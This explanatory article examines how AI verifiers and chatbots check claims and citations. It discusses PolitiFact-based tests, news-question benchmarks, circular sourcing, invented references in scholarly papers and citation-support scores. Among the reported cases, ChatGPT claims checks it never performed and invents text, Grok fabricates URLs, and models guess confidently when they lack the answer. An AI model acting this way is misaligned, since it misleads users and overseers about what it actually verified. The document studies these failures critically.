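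The summaries had the largest effect, raising macro F1 by 233 per cent on average. GPT-3.5 had condensed each PolitiFact article into a paragraph, and a search step gave the model the three, six or nine summaries most similar to the claim. The average gain is so high partly because the starting scores were low. GPT-4o Search, which started at 0.76, gained only 21 per cent.

The larger problem is that the summaries came from the same PolitiFact articles that supplied the correct labels, and each one ended with PolitiFact's verdict in brackets. When a model received six summaries, the one about the claim in question was among them 98 per cent of the time. The model could therefore score well by finding the matching summary and copying its verdict. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, still scored only 0.38 with six summaries.

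DeVerna and colleagues conclude that models are limited mainly by their access to the right information, not by how they reason about it. The result fits that conclusion, but it could also have come from models that cannot weigh evidence at all, because the summaries they were given included the verdicts. A stricter test would remove the verdicts from the summaries, or remove the matching article and leave only the sources that PolitiFact's reporters used. The search results have a similar weakness. In 46 per cent of its checks, GPT-4o Search linked to the PolitiFact article that had settled the claim, and no such article exists for most sentences in a new report.

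The low scores without evidence also need some caution, because choosing among six labels takes judgment. *Can ChatGPT fact-check?* (Abels, 2023) reports that when PolitiFact tested ChatGPT on 40 claims in 2023, ChatGPT gave the same rating as PolitiFact half the time. PolitiFact had rated Mostly True a claim that George Washington required his troops to have smallpox vaccinations, because he ordered inoculation by an older method. ChatGPT rated it False because vaccines did not exist yet. The history was not in dispute, and the ratings differed because PolitiFact read "vaccinations" more loosely.

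### Chatbots that search for themselves

Researchers can prevent a model from finding a ready-made verdict by asking about events that have only just happened. Over 14 days in February 2026, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) turned each day's BBC News stories, in six languages, into multiple-choice questions for *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*. They put the 2,100 questions to six chatbots with web search. Accuracy was 95.6 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash, 95.0 for Grok 4, 93.7 for Gemini 3 Pro, 90.4 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 85.0 for GPT-5 and 69.0 for the older GPT-4o mini. These results are much better than those of search-equipped systems a few years earlier, though the multiple-choice format helped. When the researchers repeated the test on one day's questions without the answer options, accuracy fell from 87 to about 70 per cent.

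Most of the errors came from the search. In 39 per cent of them the chatbot found nothing relevant enough, and in another 33 per cent it found a page on the right subject that gave different details. Only 3 per cent came from misreading the right page. Results on the Japanese benchmark JSFactCheckBench are consistent with this, since verifiers did worse when they had to pick the deciding passage out of several pages.

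Some of these errors would interest a magazine checker because the sources disagreed. A BBC Hindi article put Indians at 7 per cent of the world's merchant sailors, while English-language maritime sources gave 10 to 12 per cent. A chatbot that answered from the English sources was marked wrong because the test asked for the article's figure. Which figure is better may depend on how each source counted, as with the shoreline of Lake Victoria.

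The chatbots also had limited access to the original reporting. Grok cited the BBC in 28.5 per cent of its answers, but GPT-5 rarely did and Claude never did. The researchers think this is partly because the BBC forbids AI companies to collect its pages and some companies comply. Claude and GPT-5 reached the right answer through other outlets, so they could be correct without retrieving the source a checker would want to read.

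The most worrying result for a verifier is that chatbots do much worse when a question has a false detail built in. Chatbots that had answered 88 to 96 per cent of normal questions correctly got only 19 to 70 per cent of these right, and the weakest accepted the invented detail 64 per cent of the time. A verifier has an advantage because it is told that the claim may be false, whereas these chatbots were answering what looked like ordinary questions. But people who use a chatbot to check something often phrase it as an ordinary question too.

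From February 2026, Full Fact's reporters asked ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models a neutral question about each claim they were checking, just before publishing their article on it and again afterwards. In five months they found 39 major errors, 33 of them before publication. Most involved pictures or videos. For example, several models treated an AI-generated photograph of a broken window on a Ryanair plane as real.

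Once the articles were online, some of the models corrected their answers and cited Full Fact. Every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture changed its answer. This fits the PolitiFact result, in which models did well when someone else had already checked the claim. The articles did not always help, though. Two Gemini models continued to label a fake image of the Earth from a space mission as genuine. Grok withdrew a false quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then wrongly answered that he was not the mayor.

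Google and OpenAI raised reasonable objections. Google said that Full Fact had used outdated models through a developer channel, and that Google's public website consistently debunked the same claims. OpenAI pointed out that the questions contained links to social media posts instead of the image files, and a model can't examine an image it never receives. Full Fact also doesn't say how many questions it asked, so we can't calculate an error rate from its count of 39.

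The broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard published more favourable results two days later, from a test using false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports that popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to spread them uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse.

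Herbst mainly encounters AI at work through those summaries. When she looks up routine background facts on Google, she finds its AI Overviews wrong, and so unusable, about a third of the time. This is her professional impression rather than a count, but it agrees with the NPR result that such summaries are among the weaker tools. She also gave the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok WIRED's old hiring test for checkers, which asks for a plan to check a story about an alleged robocall kingpin. Claude and Gemini wrote sensible plans and noticed possible legal problems. ChatGPT invented a paragraph that was not in the story. When she then gave ChatGPT a real passage to check, it described what it would do but checked nothing. She reports that none of the others checked any facts either.

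Her wider estimate, that AI could be wrong about half the time, has less support. It draws on a March 2025 study of AI search engines and a BBC study of chatbots, and she also quotes scores from SimpleQA, a set of difficult short questions that OpenAI introduced in 2024 to test what models know without searching. These tests cover different tasks and mostly older systems, so their results can't be combined into one error rate. Results from free chatbots are also weak evidence of what a paid model can do when it has search and instructions to open every source. Her point about facts that exist only offline doesn't depend on these figures and will still hold for better models.

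### Many pages with one origin

A model that searches well may still find five pages that all repeat one source. This is called *circular sourcing*, and the newspaper errors in Heffernan's account spread the same way. Circular sourcing matters more on the web, where copying is easy and a model can now rewrite a page in seconds, so the copies may not look alike.

Search tools already cite many pages written by language models. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 questions on politics, health and the environment to four AI search engines and ran the text of 19,154 cited pages through an AI-writing detector, which flagged about 16 per cent of them. The share was 27.8 per cent for Copilot, 14.7 for Gemini, 9.4 for Perplexity and 7.3 for ChatGPT. The true figures are probably higher, because the detector rarely flags human writing but missed almost a third of 105 articles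 from sites known for publishing AI text. Pages written by a model can be accurate, but they are a problem for checkers because they seldom contain original reporting and may not show where their information came from.

Ordinary accuracy tests can fail to detect a shift towards AI-written evidence. In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) describe an experiment in which AI-written pages made up 67 per cent of a collection but more than 80 per cent of the search results. The accuracy of the answers stayed stable, so a reader who looked only at the answers would not have noticed that most of the evidence now came from models, or that it was less varied.

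A model may retrieve its own earlier answers. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) had models answer a question from web pages, turned the answers into articles, put those articles among the sources and asked again. In 79.6 per cent of 1,528 simulations, the model ended up giving essentially the same answer every time. Replacing a single source with one of these articles could start the process, because the models cited their own text more than its quality explained. The experiment shows how a dozen pages could come to agree because one model wrote them all. It doesn't show how often this happens on the real web, because two of the three designs guaranteed that the model would see its own articles. Nor does it show that the process makes answers false, because the questions had no single right answer (one asked for the best Twitch streamers). Druck and Smith work for a marketing firm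 that studies how brands appear in AI answers.

Whether a verifier notices a shared origin depends on the model. *LaunderBench* (2026) tests this with invented claims, so that a model can't already know the answer. In the easier cases, every page cites the same weak origin. In the harder ones, two separate-looking chains of pages lead to the same origin. Page 1 cites page 2, page 3 cites page 4, and pages 2 and 4 cite the origin. A verifier that opens only the first page of each chain will count two sources. In one example, Claude Opus followed the links and reported that the claim "traces to a single anonymous guess".

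*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) tests models that are told when several reports share one source. Two small models, Llama 3.2 and phi4, ignored the note and still went by the number of reports. Gemini 2.5 Pro overcorrected, trusting several reports from one source less than it would have trusted a single report, so a mistaken note could make it reject true news. Removing the copies before the model sees them protects the small models better than the note does. On real articles, this made Llama 3.2 much harder to fool with copied lies, but it also accepted 10 percentage points fewer true claims, because repetition had been making it more likely to accept those too.

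Developers have started to write the checkers' rule about independence into their systems. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) instructs a model to ask where each source's support for a claim ultimately comes from, which it calls the evidence root. Sources with the same root count once, and an article that says "multiple outlets report" adds no root of its own. The claim passes if the cited sources have at least two roots. *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) expresses a similar rule mathematically. If R(u) is the set of original sources behind record u, two records u and v are independent only if

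R(u) ≠ ∅, R(v) ≠ ∅ and R(u) ∩ R(v) = ∅.

Under this rule, records count as independent only if each has a known origin and they have no origin in common. The rule is stricter than a human checker would be. If one article rewrites an agency report and another uses the same report but adds an interview with a witness, the two count as dependent, although the interview is new evidence. The rule works only when the links between pages are visible, and many web pages don't name their sources.

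Even a correct count of roots doesn't settle whether a claim is true. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* points out that ten independent reports can repeat the same error, while a single report can be right. Lippincott needed only one source for the balloon story, because that source had been in charge of the site when the balloon came down.

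## Checking that a citation exists and supports the claim

Most model-written reports include citations, so a verifier can start from the sources the generator cited and doesn't have to track people down as Lippincott did. It still has to test each citation, and some tests are much harder than others.

### Five checks in order of difficulty

Suppose a report states that a drug reduced hospital admissions by 30 per cent, quotes a sentence from the trial, and cites a journal article by its DOI, a permanent identifier that publishers assign to articles. A verifier can check five things about that citation, roughly in order of difficulty.

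| Check | What it needs | What can still be wrong after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| The DOI or web address leads to a page | Ordinary software | The page may be a different article |
| The title, authors, journal and year match a real article | Software, plus a person for near matches | The article may not contain the quoted words |
| The quoted words appear in the article | Software with access to the full text | The words may be someone else's, or mean something different in context |
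| The article is about the subject | Light judgment | The article may not mention the 30 per cent |
| The passage, read in context, supports the claim | Careful judgment | The article itself may be wrong |

A link to a real source can fail because the page may have moved or the site may block automated visitors. An otherwise correct reference can also have the wrong DOI. *MuninAI* (2026) cites a study in which Rao and Callison-Burch checked reference entries field by field across 931 papers and found that the DOI was consistently the least accurate field. When a DOI fails, the verifier should search for the title before rejecting the citation.

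Software can also compare quotations with the cited source. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study of chatbots by the EBU, an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC, includes some examples. Asked about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity quoted a union leader on "drastic pay reductions", but in the BBC article it cited, she spoke of "savage pay cuts". A simple text search would catch that error, but it would miss ChatGPT's attribution to Volodymyr Zelensky of a quotation from one of his ministers, because the cited article contained the words and attributed them correctly.

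A person or a model can usually tell whether a source is on topic. When the Belgian broadcaster VRT asked Perplexity about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico, the answer listed nine VRT pages, including a 2012 article about a mumps outbreak. Journalists at the Finnish broadcaster Yle called such references "ceremonial citations", because they make an answer look well researched without supporting it.

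The last check requires reasoning about what a passage implies. Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's website about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not. The site was real and the search was on the right subject, but the lack of coverage didn't support that conclusion.

A small simulation from July 2026 tested a verifier that used only fixed rules. It gave each citation 100 points, then deducted some for an old source, a suspicious web domain or wording typical of conspiracy theories. Of the 100 citations it scored, about 48 were genuine and 52 fabricated. It rejected 19, all of them fabricated, and passed the other 33 fabricated ones along with the genuine ones. A rejection was therefore strong evidence that a citation was fabricated, but a pass was only weak evidence that it was genuine, since 41 per cent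 of the citations that passed (33 of 81) were fabricated, compared with 52 per cent before the check.

The researcher wrote the fabricated entries by hand, and the rules targeted conspicuous kinds of misinformation, so even the perfect record on rejections might not hold elsewhere. Other software might also do better, because the rules didn't include looking citations up in a register of publications, which is the obvious way to check that a source exists.

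### Invented references in published papers

Researchers can look up references by the million. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, took 111 million references from 2.5 million papers, searched for each title in two large academic databases, and matched 95.1 per cent. They then used a small model to remove entries that were not academic works, cleaned up garbled titles and searched again. This left 1.54 per cent, which they looked for in Google Scholar. They treated whatever was still missing as unmatched.

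Some real works also go unmatched, for example because no database lists them. Zhao and colleagues therefore used the unmatched share before the spread of language models as a baseline and attributed the later rise to models. In simplified form,

invented references ≈ (unmatched share now − unmatched share before) × number of references.

If the share rose from 1.0 to 1.4 per cent, for instance, the method would estimate 400 invented references in every 100,000. It does not identify which references are invented.

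By August 2025, the estimated share of references that were invented was 0.21 per cent on bioRxiv, an archive of biology preprints (papers posted before peer review), and 0.27 per cent in PubMed Central, which holds biomedical journal articles. It was 0.39 per cent on arXiv, used mostly by physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists, and 1.91 per cent on SSRN, which covers the social sciences and law. If the trend continued to the end of the year, these four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. When experiments between 2023 and 2025 asked models for references, 19.9 to 91.4 per cent were invented. The rates in the four collections are presumably lower because authors choose many references themselves and remove some of the fakes.

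Most of the affected papers contain only a few invented references among many real ones, so spot checks rarely find them. If one of a paper's 50 references is invented, an editor who looks up ten at random has a 20 per cent chance of picking it. Recognising an author's name doesn't help either, because the real people named as authors in invented references had on average 68.8 per cent more publications than those in comparable real references.

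Existing safeguards miss most of these references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8 per cent of the non-existent references submitted to arXiv get past its moderators, who don't routinely check reference lists. They also tracked 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references through to journal publication, and 85.3 per cent of the invented references remained after peer review. A magazine checker who opened every source would have noticed them, and a program that looked up every title could have flagged them for a person to inspect.

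An audit in The Lancet by Topaz and colleagues, which *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) summarises, found only 4,046 fabricated references in about 2.5 million biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026. Zhao and colleagues' estimate for PubMed Central in August 2025 alone is 8,140, twice as many. The Lancet figure leaves out any fabrications the audit missed, while Zhao and colleagues' estimate is a statistical excess, which could include anything else that made references harder to match. The true number may lie between them, but both audits found a steep rise. In the Lancet audit, one paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in early 2026.

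Detectors can also mistake real references for phantom ones. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17 per cent of references in recent surveys of language-model research were phantom. A second check, using reference lists from the source files of 50 surveys, found a rate of about 0.14 per cent. Nearly all of the original figure had come from errors in extracting and classifying the citations.

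When fakes are this rare, even a good detector raises mostly false alarms. At a rate of 0.14 per cent, 10,000 references contain 14 fakes. A program that wrongly flags 1 per cent of the real references will raise about 100 false alarms, so even if it catches all 14 fakes, only about one flag in eight will be correct. The fakes were also hard to recognise, because they combined real bibliographic details into publications that don't exist. Finding the author, title and journal separately proves little, because they have to belong to the same work.

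A person should check the references that software flags. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) started with 464 suspicious references in computing education papers, and manual checking confirmed only 30 as invented. The reviewers were deliberately conservative, so some of the others may also be invented. At SIGCSE TS, a conference whose 2025 and 2026 papers were both available, the confirmed number rose from 3 to 17. Researchers who study language models also cite invented references. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found them in nearly 300 papers from three leading computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025. Half of those papers came from the most recent conference.

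### How often people misreport real sources

Real references that don't support the claim are much more common than invented ones, and they were a problem long before language models. Medical researchers have studied them since the 1980s as "quotation errors", where a "quotation" is any statement that an author attributes to a source, with or without quotation marks.

Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies covering about 32,000 quotations. They estimate that 16.9 per cent were wrong in some way. About half of these were major errors, in which the source does not support the claim at all. For instance, one paper supported a claim about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome with sources that never mentioned the condition. Minor errors leave the main point intact. One paper referred to 42 patients when the source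 had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients, an error that a program would miss if it only searched the source for the number 42.

Ten years earlier, the same researchers had put the total at 25.4 per cent and major errors at 11.9 per cent, based on 28 studies (Jergas and Baethge, 2015, *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*). Those figures were higher because the analysis mostly divided the number of errors by the number of references, although authors often cite the same reference more than once. If a paper has 100 references, cited 156 times in all, and 25 errors, the rate is 25 per cent per reference but only 16 per cent per quotation. When Baethge and Jergas recalculated the total for the 28 older studies per quotation, they got 17.0 per cent, and they found no improvement over four decades. Mogull (2017), in *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles*, made a similar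 correction and arrived at 14.5 per cent.

The rates behind these averages vary widely, from 6.7 to 83 per cent across studies in the 2015 review, partly because people disagree about small errors. In the one study that measured agreement separately for minor errors, it was only 0.26, where 0 is chance level. In the newer review, agreement averaged 0.73 across the studies that reported it. The errors often mattered, too. In an earlier study of psychiatric papers, Baethge judged 21 per cent of the wrong quotations to be highly important for the paper's message and only 5 per cent to be negligible.

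Spot checks work much better here than for invented references. If 16.9 per cent of statements are wrong and the errors are spread at random, an editor who checks ten has an 84 per cent chance of finding at least one. Baethge and Jergas recommend such checks to editors and reviewers. They also advise authors to read the whole paper instead of citing from its abstract, and to place each reference directly beside the claim it supports. Placing references this way would also help models, because a link at the end of a paragraph leaves the verifier to guess which sentences it covers.

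### Citation recall and citation precision

Researchers who score the citations in a model's answer generally use two measures. *Citation recall* is the share of sentences that are fully supported by their combined citations. It usually excludes sentences that don't need a citation. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that support the sentence they are attached to. These measures are separate from the precision and recall of verdicts on PolitiFact claims, and from the recall that measures how many relevant facts an answer covers.

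Suppose an answer has ten sentences that need support and twelve citations. Seven sentences have one good citation each, and an eighth has two good citations and one irrelevant one. The remaining two have one citation each, and neither supports its sentence. The citations fully support eight sentences, so recall is 8/10, or 80 per cent. Nine citations support their sentences, so precision is 9/12, or 75 per cent.

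Either score can be high when the other is low. If the generator deleted every citation except the nine good ones, precision would rise to 100 per cent, but two sentences would still have no support. If it attached twenty links to every sentence, recall might improve because one of them happened to support the sentence, but the reader would have to open all twenty to find it. Neither score measures whether the sources are trustworthy.

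### Two large tests from 2025

CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, one of the studies behind Herbst's estimate that AI could be wrong about half the time, mostly tested the easier checks. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism took ten articles from each of 20 news publishers, gave eight AI search tools an excerpt from each article, and asked them for its headline, publisher, date and web address. Google returned the original among its first three results for every excerpt, but the AI tools answered more than 60 per cent of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Perplexity was wrong 37 per cent of the time and Grok 3 94 per cent.

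Of Grok 3's 200 citations, 154 led to error pages, and it often made up the URL even when it had identified the right article. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles, but it expressed doubt only 15 times and never declined to answer. The researchers ran each query once, in February 2025, and some publishers had blocked the tools from their sites. The researchers expected a blocked tool to respond that it couldn't find the article, so the test also measured whether the tools would decline to answer when they couldn't find one.

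The EBU study tested whether the sources supported the answers. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025, and rated 2,709 answers. Forty-five per cent had at least one significant problem. Significant sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31 per cent of answers, while 20 per cent had significant accuracy problems. Gemini raised the sourcing average considerably, with significant sourcing problems in 72 per cent of its answers, compared with 24 per cent for ChatGPT and 15 per cent each for Copilot and Perplexity.

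The category included answers with no sources at all, so these aren't rates of false citations. The prompts also asked the chatbots to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. The raters worked for the organisations whose reporting was being used, so they knew it well but also had an interest in how chatbots used it. The BBC had run a similar test a few months earlier, and the share of answers to its questions with a significant problem of any kind fell from 51 to 37 per cent between the two tests. Both 2025 studies are now best read as descriptions of old systems.

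SourceCheckup, another 2025 evaluation, tested whether the sources models cited supported their medical statements. According to *When fluency outpaces provenance*, valid links did not guarantee fully supported answers, even from models that retrieved documents before answering. A health claim may also need a source that fits the reader's circumstances. For example, a trial in adults can support a statement about a dose but may not be a good basis for treating a child.

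### Research reports with working links and weak support

In a May 2026 study of newer systems and longer texts, Onweller and colleagues scored reports by 14 models. These are the results for eight of them, in per cent. "Support" is their Fact Check score.

| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9 | 91.1 | 68.9 |
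| GPT-5.2 | 98.3 | 92.3 | 58.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2 | 83.9 | 54.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3 | 87.4 | 38.9 |
| OSS-120B | 83.9 | 68.7 | 24.4 |

Almost all of GPT-5.4's links led to working pages on the right subject, yet fewer than half of its citations passed the support check. Newer models weren't always better. GPT-5.4 scored below GPT-5.2, and Opus 4.6 scored far below Opus 4.5, although Sonnet 4.6 improved on Sonnet 4.5. All of these models now have successors, whose scores could be quite different.

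Onweller and colleagues also varied how many times two of the models could use their search tools before writing. Links and relevance stayed above 92 per cent throughout, but support fell:

| Maximum tool calls | 2 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 100 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, support (%) | 78.6 | 45.9 | 43.0 | 38.0 | 35.5 | 37.2 | 16.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, support (%) | 80.0 | 74.4 | 69.2 | 61.2 | 61.7 | 58.7 | 57.9 |

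The average fall was 42 percentage points, 62 for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Opus 4.6. Onweller and colleagues think that the models lose track of which source said what as they gather more material. That is plausible, but a report based on two searches may also make fewer and simpler claims, which are easier to support. The samples may also be small. They don't report the number of citations at each depth, and a score of 78.6 per cent could be 11 out of 14. They describe 130 research questions, but the models' success rates at producing a cited report, such as 83.3 and 96.7 per cent, are possible with 30 questions but not with 130.

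The way the study paired sentences with citations could have lowered the scores. If a paragraph has four sentences and one link at the end, the software applies the link to all four. If the writer meant the link only for the last sentence, the paragraph would get one pass and three failures. The software also judges each citation separately. If a sentence compares rainfall in Peru and Chile and cites one page for each country, the two pages together support it, so it would count towards citation recall. But a strict judge could fail both citations because neither page covers the whole comparison.

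Onweller and colleagues used a language model as the judge but don't name it. People reviewed some of its verdicts, but the paper doesn't report how often they agreed with it. For the relevance score, the judge received only the first 5,000 characters of a page, roughly 800 words. Onweller and colleagues don't say whether the same limit applied to the support score. If it did, a correct figure from page 30 of a government report would have failed, because the judge counted anything it couldn't find as unsupported. If searching more leads a model to longer documents, the limit could also explain part of the fall.

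The 39 to 77 per cent range for leading models has so many possible sources of error that it is better evidence that a working link is a poor guide to whether the source supports the claim than a measure of how many citations were bad. Comparing it directly with the 16.9 per cent error rate in medical journals would be unfair, because the human raters in those studies worked under different rules. They sometimes counted a citation to a review article as an error even if the review reported the fact correctly, whereas Onweller and colleagues' judge would have passed it.

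### Finding where a citation went wrong

A failed citation can mean that the model invented the claim, or that it read a good source and then cited the wrong one. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) tried to tell these cases apart in three open-source research systems. Each system divides the work among several models. Searchers condense web pages, researchers in most cases write notes from the results, and an orchestrator directs the work and assembles the report.

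The method starts with a sentence in the report that its citations don't support. A judge model searches everything the orchestrator received for passages that back the sentence. If they don't fully support it, the orchestrator made something up. If they do, the judge checks whether those passages had citations of their own and whether the orchestrator carried them over. If the orchestrator did everything correctly, the method repeats the test on whichever model supplied the passage.

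Hirsch and colleagues checked citations against the page text that the systems had saved while working, so a paywall or later edit could not make a good citation fail. On 20 research questions, citation recall was 58.7 per cent for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5 for MS-Agent and 7.1 for TrajectoryKit. About 31 per cent of the errors in AI-Q's reports were inventions. In the rest, the orchestrator or a researcher had material that supported the sentence but lost or never had the citation for it. MS-Agent sometimes cited the number of an internal note, which is useless to a reader. For TrajectoryKit, which ran on a much smaller model, 95 per cent of the errors were inventions, and it often attached a precise but made-up statistic to a source that didn't contain it.

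The judge, GPT-5 mini, chose the same label as the human annotators, from six options, for 76 per cent of 50 sentences from AI-Q. The split between inventions and lost citations is therefore approximate, but this level of disagreement is unlikely to explain the gap between AI-Q and TrajectoryKit.

Many of the errors seem to arise when a system combines documents. Only 0.9 per cent of the sampled sentences had an error when MS-Agent's searcher summarised one page at a time, compared with 62 per cent when AI-Q's searcher summarised all the pages from a search together. The systems used different models, so this isn't a clean comparison, but it is consistent with the fall in support that Onweller and colleagues found as the number of searches increased.

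Hirsch and colleagues then tested two simple repairs to AI-Q on 50 questions. One gave the orchestrator short extracts from the original pages in place of the researchers' notes. The other added an instruction not to use information without a citation. Before the changes, citation precision was 87.6 per cent and recall was 64.5 per cent, so most citations were sound but many sentences lacked adequate ones. The extracts raised precision to 94.1 per cent and recall to 69.7 per cent, and the added instruction raised them to 91.0 and 69.6 per cent. The standard errors for recall were three to four points, so chance could explain some of the five-point gain. With either repair, about three in ten of the sentences that needed a citation still lacked adequate support.

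## Handling claims that cannot be verified

A claim may be true even when a checker can find no source to support it, so the checker has to decide what to do with it. The New Yorker usually cuts such claims, but there are less drastic options.

One way to handle a claim that cannot be verified is to state only the part that is known. Zach Helfand's history of The New Yorker's fact-checking department, published in the magazine in September 2025, mentions Aaron and Bryce Dessner of the rock band the National. The magazine stopped calling them identical twins when neither brother could confirm it, since the description is still true without the word "identical". A DNA test would settle the matter, but a magazine can't reasonably ask for one.

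Another option is to hedge. Ian Frazier wrote that there was no such place as Siberia, even though it appears on maps. The magazine changed the sentence to "Officially, there is no such place as Siberia."

A checker can also attribute the claim to whoever made it. The sentence "The bridge is unsafe, according to an engineer" is true if an engineer said so, even if the bridge is safe. Attribution works best when readers can judge how much the speaker is likely to know. It is a poor way to make an unverified accusation publishable, because repeating a libel can still be libel even if the source is named.

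Finally, the checker can write "on author" beside a fact on the proof, which means the writer alone vouches for it. Time's green dots served partly the same purpose. An "on author" mark suits details that only the writer saw, such as the colour of a tablecloth at lunch with a source. Readers never see the mark, so in print the fact looks the same as one the checker confirmed with three documents.

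A good hedge is informative, though writers object that having "reportedly" or "according to" in every sentence makes prose tiring to read and makes the writer seem unsure of things they know. In the claim that Siberia officially doesn't exist, "officially" specifies the sense in which this is true, and arguably makes the line funnier. "Reportedly" often adds nothing, because it leaves out who reported the claim. Similarly, a language model that puts "may" in every sentence is seldom wrong, but the reader can't tell which of its statements are doubtful.

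### Four kinds of unverifiable claim

The right option depends on why the checker cannot verify a claim. For example, the invented passage about the town of Alder included the claims that its swimming pool reopened in 2021 and that the pool was beautiful.

| Problem | What the checker has | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence found | Nothing about the pool | Search elsewhere or telephone the town hall |
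| Evidence that does not decide | Council minutes from November 2020 that plan a reopening the next summer | Look for a record from that summer |
| Conflicting evidence | A newspaper that dates the reopening to 2021 and an annual report that dates it to 2022 | Find out why they differ, or give both dates |
| Not a factual statement | The word "beautiful" | Leave it as the writer's opinion |

Benchmarks often put several of these four problems under "not enough information". JSFactCheckBench did separately count the claims that nobody could check and the 29 per cent that the evidence left open. *AVeriTeC* (2023), a collection of 4,568 real-world claims, has a separate verdict for conflicting evidence and cherry-picking (choosing only the facts that suit the claim). If a verifier uses a single label for all four problems, its users can't tell whether to search again, ask the writer or leave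 the sentence alone.

### Why "not found" does not mean "false"

In *LLMpedia* (2026), a project that turns a model's knowledge into encyclopedia articles, the verifier may call a claim refuted only if the evidence contains a statement that contradicts it, such as a founding date of 1920 when the claim says 1850. If the evidence doesn't mention the matter, the verdict is "insufficient". Without this rule, a verifier might treat missing evidence as contradiction, and the articles would appear to contain more false claims than they do.

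An empty search can still be a reason for doubt, depending on how likely it was to succeed. Suppose that 80 per cent of the claims in a report are true, and that a search never finds support for a false one. If *s* is the chance that it finds support for a true one, then after an empty search

P(true) = 0.8(1 − *s*) / (0.8(1 − *s*) + 0.2).

For the result of a national election, *s* might be 0.9, and the probability falls from 80 to 29 per cent. For Herbst's question about a Burger King at a Los Angeles intersection in 1979, *s* might be 0.2, and the probability falls only to 76 per cent.

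The strict rule can also keep a model from giving a verdict that the evidence supports. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) tested a small open model, Qwen 3.5 9B, on 293 claims from three benchmarks. For four of the claims, the evidence showed that the story had started on a satirical or fabricated news site. The benchmark's verdict was "refuted", but the model answered that it didn't have enough information, because the passages did not discuss the supposed event. Most fact-checkers would call such a story false.

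False alarms and misses do different kinds of harm. A false alarm can remove an accurate sentence, but it can also do more damage. If a fact-checking site treats an empty search as disproof, it may wrongly accuse a politician of making something up. A miss can be worse than not checking the claim at all, because the false claim then appears to have passed a check. Leaving every claim unresolved would avoid both errors, but a person would then have to do all the checking.

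### Why models guess

Models often give an answer when they should admit they don't know. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" traces models' guesses to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns to imitate a large collection of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so the model can't work out one that it hasn't memorised. The paper's analysis predicts that if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the model will get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

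Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know", but the usual tests discourage this. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for that answer, and the tenth gave at most partial credit. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average. Developers who train and select models for high scores on such tests will therefore get models that guess. Giving the model a search tool doesn't remove this incentive, because when the search is inconclusive, a guess still has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

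The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. Suppose a right verdict earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *k* points and abstaining (giving no verdict) earns 0. If the verifier has probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is

*p* − *k*(1 − *p*).

This is greater than 0 when *p*(1 + *k*) > *k*, so the verifier should answer only if

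*p* > *k*/(*k* + 1).

With no penalty, any guess is worthwhile. A penalty of 1 sets the threshold at 50 per cent, a penalty of 3 at 75 per cent and a penalty of 9 at 90 per cent. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for the 75 per cent threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

A publisher could set its own penalties. If the penalty is 9 points for accepting a false claim and 1 point for rejecting a true one, the verifier should accept claims that are more than 90 per cent likely to be true, reject those below 50 per cent and leave the rest unresolved. Abstaining should also carry a penalty if somebody then has to check the claim. If that penalty is *c* points, the threshold falls to (*k* − *c*)/(*k* + 1). With *k* = 3 and *c* = 0.2, it falls from 75 to 70 per cent.

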